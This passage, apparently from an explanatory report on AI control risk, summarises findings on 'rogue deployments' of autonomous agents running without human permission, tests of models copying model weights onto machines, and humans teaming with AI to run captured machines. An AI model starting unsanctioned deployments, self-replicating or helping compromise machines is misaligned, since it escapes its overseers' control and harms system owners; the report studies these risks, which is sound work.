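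METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines a related risk inside AI companies, the "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the companies' own agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. But according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR also found that the agents lacked the judgement and reliability to sustain one against a serious investigation.

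Those findings are from early 2026, and models have improved quickly since. In Air and colleagues' tests, the success rate rose from 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Both were copying a Qwen model because they had no access to their own files. A model's need for hardware, money and model access is therefore more reassuring than its inability to break into computers, because companies control those resources and can withdraw them.

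A person working with an AI system could fill most of the gaps in the table. The person would supply the goal, the money and the accounts, and the model would handle each captured machine individually, which is hard for a human to do across thousands of differently configured agents. Carbonato's operators already divide the work with their agents in much the same way.
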